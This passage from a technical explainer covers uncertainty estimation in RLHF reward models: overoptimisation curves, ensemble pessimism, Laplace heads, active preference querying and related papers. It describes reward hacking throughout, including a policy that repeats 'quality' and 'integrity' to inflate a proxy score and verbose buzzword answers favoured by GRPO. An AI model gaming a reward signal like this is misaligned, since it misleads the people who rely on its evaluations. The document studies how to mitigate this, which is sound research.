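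The shrinkage formula alone can't explain these curves. With Gaussian errors of one size, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors had a different distribution or some other kind of failure was involved. The best-of-100 example illustrates the first possibility, because mixing two sizes of Gaussian error gives a curve that rises and then falls.

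The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. It uses the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment can't detect mistakes they share. Its labels were also free of noise, whereas people often disagree. The pattern still holds more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

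Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit follows from two facts. First, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and in this model the comparisons give no information about any other answer. Second, the best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most s√(2 log N) above the mean.

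With 50,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the data support a gain of at most 3.0 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence of more than about 4.6 brings no further guaranteed benefit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 3.7. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. Such a close fit is surprising for so crude a model, since real reward models do generalise from one answer to another.

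### Three ways to be cautious

Most work on uncertain rewards trains an ensemble of reward models and combines their scores cautiously. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger compared three rules in a synthetic set-up like that of Gao and colleagues: average the members' scores, take the lowest score, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance. They found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula,

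cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible scores r of one answer. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who may shift the distribution of scores downwards but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. If β is very large, the adversary can't move anything, and the result is the average. If β is close to zero, the result is the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, it is exactly μ − v/(2β).

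Suppose five reward models score one answer 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and all five score a second answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 5 to 3, but the lower minimum, 1 to 3. With β = 1, the first answer scores 2.6 under the full formula and 2.5 under the Gaussian version, so the second answer, which scores 3 under both, ranks higher.

The Gaussian version can go badly wrong when β is small. At β = 0.25 it gives the first answer −5, well below the score from any of the five models, while the full formula gives 1.4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate more than a mean and a variance, and even the variance estimate is unreliable.

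The paper also derives a reward from a Bayesian argument in which exp(r/β) is the probability that an answer is "optimal". Averaging this over the uncertainty gives the same formula with the signs flipped, so for Gaussian scores it adds v/(2β) to the mean. Uncertainty then raises an answer's reward, so Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't justify a penalty. Justifying one requires distrust of the posterior, or a belief that a bad answer does more harm than missing a good one. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test which value of β works best in training.

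### Members that differ by a constant

The undetermined constant in a reward model's scores also distorts an ensemble's confidence about which answer is better. If the two networks from the earlier example, whose scores always differ by 5 points, give answer A scores of 2 and 7 and answer B scores of 0 and 5, both assign a probability of 0.88 to A being better.

*RewardUQ* turns an ensemble's scores into an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean, which is 4.5 ± 7.1 for A and 2.5 ± 7.1 for B. The implied probability that a person prefers A ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, even though the ensemble members agree completely on how A compares with B.

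A shared constant can affect the choice among answers to the same prompt. It adds the same penalty to each answer, and so cancels, if the networks agree about everything else. But suppose the second network scores answer C 6 points higher than the first does, and answer D 4 points higher. With the constant of 5 removed, the networks disagree by 1 point about each answer. The standard deviations of the raw scores are 4.2 for C and 2.8 for D, so a penalty of one standard deviation favours D by 1.4 points, even though the remaining disagreement is the same for both answers.

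Taking the lowest score is no safer. Unless the real disagreement exceeds 5 points, the first network's score is always the lowest, so the second network has no influence.

*RewardUQ* adds a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the loss for each pair to keep scores near zero, an idea it takes from Eisenstein and others. If a network scores a pair 7 and 5, the scores with the same gap that make this term smallest are 1 and −1. The term therefore pulls two networks that give the same gap towards the same scores. *RewardUQ* describes adding the term as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

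Developers who don't measure uncertainty on the gap between two answers can instead fix the problem after training by subtracting each network's average score for a prompt before comparing networks. Gao and colleagues shifted each proxy so that its average score for the original language model's answers was zero. This shift removes a constant shared by all prompts, but networks can still differ by a separate constant on each prompt.

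### Mistakes that every member makes

Even with the constants removed, ensemble members tend to make the same mistakes because they usually learn from the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained language model. Averaging can't remove a shared mistake, and disagreement between the members doesn't reveal it.

In the best-of-100 example, the error on unfamiliar answers had a variance of 9. Suppose five reward models each have this error variance, but 8 of the 9 units come from an error they all share. Averaging the models reduces the remaining unit to 0.2, so the error of the ensemble's mean has a variance of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 2.9, barely below the 3 of a single model. The five models' scores differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 1. A developer who takes this disagreement as the size of the error would make the mistake in the last column of the table.

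Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general result. If each of J models has error variance v, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

v (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this approaches ρv, not zero. The five models above have ρ = 8/9 and are equivalent to about 1.1 independent models. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

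They also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone. If every model scores confident-sounding answers 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if people really liked such answers 2 points more. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a task with checkable answers.

Eisenstein and others similarly concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of their paper's title. Afrin and Shihab recount that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, rather than differing only in their fine-tuning on preferences, but every member remained open to some of the same tricks. Few developers can afford to pretrain several language models. Hahami and colleagues add that, in the same experiments, taking the lowest score could do worse than averaging if the ensemble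 was small or its members were too alike.

Afrin and Shihab ran a small test on problems with known answers. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, and five automated judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, so that was the most any selection rule could achieve. Averaging the five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, against 7.5% for the best single judge. Penalising disagreement raised this to 10.8%, as did taking the lowest score. The differences between the rules are well within the noise, and all of them fell far short of 37%. Compared with the average single judge, using five gained 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test covered one task and a language model that got only 3% of its answers right, so it is weak evidence about stronger systems.

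### Asking people about disagreements

Ensemble disagreement can also guide data collection. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked contractors to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to choosing the most informative question, and found that it made learning worse on some tasks.

The results for language models are no more encouraging. Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of language reward models in 2022. According to Afrin and Shihab, choosing questions by the ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual errors.

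Shared mistakes would explain some of this. If all the members of an ensemble score a bad answer too high, they agree about it, so a system that selects answers by disagreement won't send it to a person, even though it needs checking. Disagreement is also a poor guide if it comes mostly from arbitrary constants in the members' scores, or from the different random starting points of a few members.

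### Laplace-LoRA reward models

In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied their Laplace-LoRA method to reward models to see whether it would reduce overoptimisation. The gold model had 7 billion weights, the language model 1.4 billion and the proxy reward model 70 million.

They fine-tuned the proxy with LoRA on the gold model's choices, then used the Laplace approximation to give each score a Gaussian distribution. They subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the score. They drew 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which let them estimate the best-of-n result for every n up to a KL divergence of about 8.4.

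Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced the fall, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. An ordinary ensemble of reward models did much better than a single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to every member of the ensemble did better still. The penalty grew with n, as expected if the highest raw scores come increasingly from unfamiliar answers.

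This is the most direct evidence that an approximate posterior over weights helps with overoptimisation, but it has limits. The proxy was a hundred times smaller than the gold model and very small by current standards, so it probably made many errors that were easy to flag. The penalty used the variance of each answer's score, which includes variance from the constant for the prompt that no comparison could have determined. Yang and colleagues state that the benefits carry over to reinforcement learning, but they report results only for best-of-n.

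Reinforcement learning can go badly wrong without a penalty. After long training against a proxy, a language model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It wrote a long passage that kept repeating phrases about ensuring "quality" and "integrity". The proxy scored the passage 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

### Comparing methods side by side

Most studies of uncertain rewards use one method and measure only the final result. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the uncertainty estimates themselves:

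- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all read the same embedding from a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters;
- Monte Carlo dropout on a language model trained directly on preferences;
- a single linear layer with a Laplace approximation, on top of a frozen language model.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models. They started from the Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, or from versions of up to 8 billion weights that another team had fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods need much more computation, so they tested those only on models of up to 4 billion weights.

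The linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model already tuned for preferences gave higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. The two methods that keep the language model frozen benefited most, because they can't improve the embeddings they receive. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that fine-tune it. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so the researchers think much of it could have done better with a different starting model.

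A possible explanation is that a reward model could learn most of what it needs from the 26 million pairs, which left less for the uncertainty method to improve. If so, the result is stronger evidence about the value of data than about the quality of any approximation.

Improvements in the overall ranking shrank as models got larger. The researchers attribute this to larger models being more overconfident, which their measure penalises. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident on the few comparisons where they were more certain. Calibration was reasonable overall, with expected calibration errors typically below 0.1. The error in the upper and lower bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-weight general-purpose model, which may be a sign of overfitting.

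The ranking depends on a score that the researchers designed. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The score is the number of confident correct predictions, divided by the number of correct ones plus 0.2 times the number of wrong ones, minus the same ratio with correct and wrong exchanged. A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident on 40 of those 80 and on 5 of the 20 it gets wrong, scores 40/84 − 5/36, or 0.34. A model with the same accuracy and no uncertainty is confident in every prediction and scores 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40.

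The score can therefore rank a model with no uncertainty estimate above one whose estimate separates right from wrong predictions fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs, and they screened out badly calibrated settings before using it to tune each method. The number of confident predictions also depends on the width of the intervals. They used two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and half a standard deviation for the linear layer.

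*RewardUQ* deliberately does not test uncertainty estimates inside reinforcement learning, because the many settings of a run would obscure the quality of the estimates. That is sensible for comparing estimates, but RewardBench consists of comparisons that people assembled in advance. A method could rank well on RewardBench and still be confidently wrong about the strange answers that optimisation produces.

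### Penalties during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-n because the language model changes as it trains. Best-of-n draws every answer from the original model, whereas each reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next batch, so unfamiliar answers can become common.

A fair test also has to show that a penalty does more than slow training down. When Gao and colleagues penalised KL divergence in reinforcement learning, the gold score still depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their settings. An uncertainty penalty should do better, because it lowers some answers' rewards more than others'. To show this, an experiment would have to compare the gold score with and without the penalty at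 the same KL divergence.

Some training methods make errors in the reward worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, scores several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, and training then makes the good answer less likely.

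Their method predicts a range for each score and treats the width of the range as noise. It multiplies each answer's standardised score by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

This has the same form as the shrinkage factor in the best-of-100 example. A wide range for the long answer would shrink its +1.66 close to zero. But the method still subtracts the ordinary mean of the group, which the bad score has pulled up to 9, so the good answer would be slightly negative.

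Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model. They measured how well it predicted ratings on the half of the test items with the narrowest ranges. It beat every other method they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On one dataset it explained 54.3% of the variance in the ratings, against 52.7% for the next best. They leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work and note that the ranges may become unreliable as the language model moves away from the data used to calibrate them.

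Other researchers have built uncertainty into the training itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a term that discourages answers whose internal representations are far from those of the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. It shows mathematically that this term acts as an uncertainty penalty, since it lowers the reward most when an answer departs in directions where the earlier answers varied little. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the image-generation method GARDO is based on the idea that reward hacking tends to happen where the reward model is most uncertain.

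*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) sets up a more controlled comparison, in which all the agents receive the same deliberately corrupted reward and are judged by a hidden true reward. Its method scales down the reward when an ensemble disagrees or when simulated human feedback varies, weighting the two equally. Ensemble disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but feedback also varies when people have different tastes, as with the gold and silver necklaces. Discounting for that reason would push an agent away from answers that divide people, even if the reward model has measured the division perfectly. Because the feedback is simulated, the comparison also doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

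*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking in later online training. It trained language models on fixed preference data with different strengths of a term that keeps them close to a reference model, then continued training them online against a learned reward. The paper attributes the increase in hacking to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. The reward came from three models with 1.7 billion weights each, trained on resampled data, and their disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty. The conservatism was a limit on how far the language model could move during offline training, not a penalty on uncertain rewards, so the result is not direct evidence against such penalties. It does undermine the common assumption that a cautious start makes later optimisation safe.

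## Can the inference be confined to a small part of the network?

A full covariance matrix over 7 billion weights would take up 98 exabytes, and even a LoRA adapter has millions of uncertain weights. Developers can shrink the problem further by fixing nearly every weight at its trained value and putting a distribution only on the few that remain, usually those in the last layer. With a few thousand uncertain weights, they can keep every correlation between the weights. The resulting uncertainty covers only those weights, so its usefulness depends on what the fixed weights already compute.

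### A linear head

A reward model built on a language model turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding z, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Its last layer, the linear head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the score is r = θ·z, where θ is the list of weights. If only θ is uncertain, the language model needs to process each answer only once. Scoring the stored embedding with another candidate head then takes 4,096 multiplications.

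Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks A over B is σ(θ·u), where u = z_A − z_B is the difference between the embeddings. The log of this probability never curves upwards as θ changes, and the log of a Gaussian prior curves downwards everywhere, so the posterior has exactly one peak. The covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, which take 34 megabytes. The posterior still has no exact formula, but a Laplace approximation suits a distribution with one peak. Its curvature matrix is

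H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice and λ is 1 divided by the prior variance. This is the Gauss–Newton formula from earlier, and here it is exact because the score is linear in θ. The matrix uᵢuᵢᵀ is non-zero only for features on which the two answers differ, so a comparison gives information only about those. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.018 for a predicted gap of 4, because a choice that was almost certain in advance reveals little.

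A score has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and the gap between two scores has standard deviation √(uᵀH⁻¹u). The gap is again the better quantity to use because features that both answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in u.

Suppose the embedding has two features, detail and politeness, and their weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Twelve people each compare two equally polite answers, one of which is a unit more detailed, and six pick the more detailed answer. The best-fitting weight on detail is 0, so every pᵢ is 0.5, and the entry of H for detail is 12 × 0.25 + 1 = 4. The standard deviation of the detail weight therefore falls from 1 to 1/√4 = 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.51. None of the answers compared differed in politeness, so the standard deviation of the politeness weight is still 1.

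A system that asks people questions one at a time needs a new H after every answer. Each pᵢ depends on the current head, so the whole sum changes whenever the head does. The practical algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) drops the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so each new comparison adds one term to the matrix. *RewardUQ* does the same. In the example, the entry for detail becomes 12 + 1 = 13 and the standard deviation 0.28.

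| | With the factors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Detail, if the votes split 6 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Detail, if all 12 people pick the detailed answer | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Politeness | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut makes the model too confident about detail, and its confidence is the same however people vote. Unanimous votes should leave more uncertainty about the size of the weight than split votes do, because any large positive weight fits them. The overcounting is worse for predictable comparisons. A toss-up counts 4 times as much as it should, while a comparison with a predicted gap of 4 counts 57 times as much.

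Das and colleagues call the worst such ratio κ. They prove that the uncertainty from the simplified matrix, multiplied by √κ, is never too small, provided that the prior term in that matrix is multiplied by κ. With κ = 4, the example gives 1/√16 × 2 = 0.5, the correct value. But κ can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, so the guarantee may be very loose. An error that scales all the uncertainties equally doesn't change which question is chosen, because that depends only on their ranking, but it does matter when the uncertainty is subtracted from a reward.

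Developers can also use a head to check the direction of a reinforcement learning step, which depends on whether an answer scores above or below its group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the head's weights would have to move to reverse that direction. This distance is the answer's lead over the average divided by the length of z − z̄, where z is the answer's embedding and z̄ is the group's average embedding. It treats all changes to the weights of the same size alike, whereas a Laplace approximation uses the data to distinguish them. Suppose two answers each lead by 0.6 because each has one extra unit of a different feature, so the distance is 0.6 for both. If people have often compared answers that differ in the first feature, its weight might have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the chance that the first answer's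 lead is really negative is 2%. If they have compared answers that differ in the second feature only twice, the standard deviation might be 0.8 and the chance 23%.

### Sampling rewards for video games

Brown and colleagues, whose laptop sampling came up earlier, worked on Atari video games, where the total reward of a play-through is the sum of the rewards on thousands of screens. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), has four steps:

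1. Train a network on recorded play-throughs to turn each screen into 64 features, and then freeze it.
2. Define the reward of a screen as w·φ, where φ is the list of features and w holds 64 unknown weights.
3. Add up the features over each play-through and store the total, Φ. The total reward is then w·Φ.
4. Run a Markov chain over w, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood of people's choices between play-throughs.

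Step 3 saves most of the computation. With 12 play-throughs, scoring them all with a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however long the games lasted. Brown and colleagues used all 66 pairs of play-throughs and drew 100,000 samples of w in about five minutes on a laptop, without its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics card for a single sample. The five minutes don't include training the features beforehand or training an agent on the learned reward afterwards.

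The stored totals also make it easy to evaluate a new agent. One runs the agent, averages its feature totals, and multiplies the average by every sampled w. This gives a distribution over the agent's total reward, whose 5th percentile serves as a cautious estimate. The researchers tried this on agents of known quality, including one that did nothing. In Beam Rider such an agent survives until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps, and in Breakout it never releases the ball.

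| Game and agent | True score | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

When agents are ranked by the average, doing nothing beats all the partly trained agents in both games, probably because the learned reward gives a small bonus for every step survived. Ranking by the 5th percentile avoids this mistake, but in Breakout it also rejects by far the best agent, whose true score was almost ten times that of the agent it would choose. The best recorded play-through had scored only 32, so the data gave little evidence about hitting the upper rows of bricks. Cautious ranking therefore avoids some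 reward hacking but also rejects good behaviour that looks unfamiliar.

Asking people for more rankings solves this better than a penalty does. Brown and colleagues added two play-throughs to the original 12, ranking one from the best agent above them and one from the agent that did nothing below them. When they ran the sampler again, the 5th percentile was 289 for the best agent and −13.5 for the agent that did nothing.

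### Information gain

Two well-chosen play-throughs were enough in Breakout, but a system needs a way to choose them. A standard measure of how informative an answer would be is its information gain, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the answer. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled models' predictions. Zhou and Biyik use it to pick each question in their active-learning method.

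The entropy of the average prediction alone would be a poor way to choose questions. A system that asked about the least predictable choice would keep asking about the gold and silver necklaces, even if every sampled model predicted an even split and another answer would provide no new information.

Das and colleagues' rule, which picks the pair with the most uncertain gap, has the opposite weakness. It would pick a pair with a predicted gap of 5 ± 1 over one with a gap of 0 ± 0.5, although the answer to the first is almost certain. The information gain is less than 0.01 bits for the first pair and about 0.04 for the second. Dropping the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes the rule cruder still, because the uncertainties then don't depend on people's answers, so with a fixed pool of pairs the algorithm would choose the same questions whatever people said.

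Even this crude rule did well in tests. Das and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of film reviews, in which an automated classifier preferred the more positive review. Training on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by their rule, gave higher accuracy than training on 40% chosen at random. The rule doesn't use the classifier's preferences, so the gain must come from covering a wide variety of embedding differences.

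They also prove that random questions can fail badly. Suppose that on 999 of 1,000 prompts the better answer is the more detailed one, and on the remaining prompt it is less detailed but much more polite. Fifty random questions will probably miss that prompt, and the learner would then conclude that only detail matters and get that prompt wrong. The proof measures error on the worst prompt, so the learner counts as failing even though it is right on the other 999. Whether that is the right standard depends on how much harm one bad answer can do.

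### A subspace instead of a layer

The uncertain part doesn't have to be a layer. PreferenceEKF, the method of Zhou and Biyik, lets weights throughout the network vary, but only along 200 directions. Every allowed setting has the form

w = w* + Ac,

where w* is a trained setting, c is a list of 200 coordinates, and A is a fixed matrix with one column for each direction. To find the directions, the researchers train the network on a small starting set of comparisons, record the weights along the way, and keep the 200 directions that best describe how the weights moved. Their main tests used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 5,000 weights. The covariance matrix shrinks from about 12 million distinct entries to 20,100.

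PreferenceEKF stores a mean and a covariance matrix Σ for c, and updates both after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. One update goes as follows:

1. Predict the probability p that the person picks A, and compute its slope g with respect to each coordinate.
2. Compute S = gᵀΣg + V, the total variance expected in the answer, where V is a fixed allowance for noise.
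3. Compute the gain K = Σg / S, which sets how far each coordinate should move.
4. Add K(y − p) to the mean, where y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 otherwise.
5. Subtract KgᵀΣ from the covariance.

In the one-weight model from earlier, the gap starts with mean 0 and variance 1, so p is 0.5 and g is 0.25. If V is 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss, then S is 0.3125 and K is 0.8. After a vote for A, the mean is 0.40 and the variance is 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.89. The exact mean and standard deviation are 0.41 and 0.91.

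The filter can discard each answer after using it, whereas the other methods must retrain on all the answers so far. But it approximates the logistic curve by a straight line at its current estimate and never corrects that approximation when the estimate improves. So errors from the first few answers, when the estimate is poorest, persist to the end.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation and sampling over the last layer. They used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method used 60 questions per task, each comparing two 50-step clips. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices at least as well as every other method. It was about 5 times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. It also did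 best when every method used only five sampled networks.

The team tried choosing questions by information gain, by the entropy of the prediction, and by disagreement between sampled networks. Only information gain made all five methods at least as good as asking random questions.

Despite these advantages, agents trained on the reward models from the different methods performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of agents trained on the true reward. Also, a program generated most of the answers by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so the likelihood in the filter was close to correct by construction.

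Real answers from many people were harder to predict, and none of the methods did it well. Zhou and Biyik point out that a single Gaussian has one peak and suits the preferences of one person. They suggest particle filters, which track many candidate settings but are slower. Having only one peak can't be the whole explanation, though, because an ensemble can cover several and also did poorly. A reward model that gives each clip one score can't represent two groups who want different things, however well one approximates its posterior.

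The researchers also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models. Storage is one obstacle, because for a 7-billion-weight model and 200 directions, A would have 1.4 trillion entries and take 5.6 terabytes. For a LoRA adapter with 6 million weights and the same number of directions, it would take a manageable 4.8 gigabytes. Random directions need no starting data, and in one ablation they performed as well as the learned ones with enough of them, but more directions need more storage.

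### Small networks on a language model's embeddings

Similar ideas work on language models if the uncertain part takes the embeddings as input. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) froze Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and trained ten small networks to score its embeddings. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units and starts from different random weights. A penalty for moving far from those weights keeps the networks different where data are scarce.

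For each prompt, Gemini Nano writes 100 answers, and the system chooses two of them for a rater to compare. The researchers tested four ways to choose:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random, which is common practice.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward network and favours answers that it scores highly.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the ten networks' predicted probabilities vary most.
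- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite answer, then repeats this until it gets a different favourite.

Each system's score was how often its best-of-100 answer beat an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many questions to match the score that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Some of that gain comes from using a reward model to choose which answers to compare. Double Thompson sampling also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, a comparison that isolates the value of the uncertainty estimates.

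Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept asking about answers that were already clearly bad. If all ten networks rate an answer as poor but differ on how poor, asking about it gives information that won't change the choice of the best answer. This helps reconcile the result with the success of information gain in PreferenceEKF. Zhou and Biyik measured how well a reward model predicts all choices, so information about bad clips counted as much as any other, whereas a system that only has to find good answers can ignore much of it.

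The team also tested whether the ten networks' disagreement was informative by scoring the probability they gave to several answers jointly. Joint scores can reveal uncertainty that single predictions hide. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the first and 50% for the second. The ten networks and a single network did about equally well on single answers, but the ten did much better on joint ones.

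These results are more encouraging than those of Gleave and Irving, whose ensembles chose questions no better than chance. One possible reason is that choosing questions by disagreement alone, like infomax, leads to questions about matters that don't affect the final choice. Another is that the rater here was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. It follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which people don't, and it came from the same family of language models as the system being trained.

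Dwaracherla and colleagues' improvements levelled off as the number of questions grew, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the small networks. They expect better performance from tuning the language model as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead trained all 9 billion weights of a reward model and represented its uncertainty with several small networks on top. Using fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their system matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000.

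Uncertainty accounts for only part of that tenfold gain. The system also updated the language model after every batch of 64 prompts, so the answers it submitted for comparison kept improving, and it added a small positive constant to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance. The researchers project that the system trained on a million choices would match standard RLHF trained on a billion. Their experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the baseline's curve by a factor of 5,000.

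### Non-negative factors

Another way to restrict the uncertain part is to give it more structure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* replaces the usual embedding and head with two lists of non-negative numbers. One list gives the strength of each of K factors in a particular answer, and the other gives each factor's value, which is the same for all answers. The score is the sum of each factor's strength times its value. If the factor values are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer with strengths 2, 0 and 3 scores 2 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.3.

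Both lists have Gamma priors, which favour values near zero. The priors are meant to make each answer use few factors, and to make the model drop factors, such as length, that merely correlate with people's choices. If the third factor is length and the prior pushes its value from 0.1 to 0, writing more no longer helps.

The model learns by variational inference, using Weibull distributions as the approximating family. These cover positive numbers and allow the same kind of reparameterisation as Gaussians. The language model computes the two Weibull parameters for each strength in an answer, while the distributions over the factor values are the same for all answers. Training maximises an ELBO and also updates the language model's weights, without placing a distribution over them.

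The paper reports that this substantially reduces overoptimisation and does better than strong baselines on unfamiliar data. It attributes the benefit to sparsity as well as uncertainty, and the design does seem to do more to restrict the reward than to measure uncertainty. The function that sets the scale of each strength can output exactly zero, which removes the factor from that answer with complete certainty. If the language model fails to recognise a factor in an unfamiliar text, the distribution will not reflect that failure. Because the values are non-negative, no factor can lower a score, so the model can penalise rudeness, for example, only by having a factor for its absence.

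### Does the frozen part represent what people care about?

All of these methods need the fixed weights to capture the features that people use to judge. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that they do, since a language model's embeddings are general and rich, and only the weights of the head depend strictly on the preference data. As support, it cites experiments in which researchers retrained only the last layer of a network that had learned a misleading pattern. A small dataset without the pattern was enough to make the network much more robust, so its embeddings must already have contained the right features.

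Those experiments show that the assumption can hold, but a Bayesian head gives no warning when it fails. Suppose the embedding records detail and politeness but not whether the legal cases cited in an answer exist. Lawyers compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is a unit more detailed and only one answer cites exclusively real cases, which is the more detailed answer half of the time. The lawyers always pick the answer with the real cases. The head learns a weight of about 0 for detail, with a standard deviation of 1/√(1,000 × 0.25 + 1), or 0.06. It predicts 50% for every pair and attributes almost all of the uncertainty to the lawyers' tastes, although they agree completely. Another 1,000 comparisons would reduce the standard deviation to 0.04 without improving the predictions.

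If two answers differ only in whether the cases are real, their embeddings are identical and u is zero. The predicted gap and its standard deviation are both 0, so a penalty based on √(uᵀH⁻¹u) would do nothing to stop a system from inventing cases. Developers could look for such missing features by asking several people about the same pair. If nearly all of them agree while the model predicts 50% with little epistemic uncertainty, the embedding probably lacks information that people are using.

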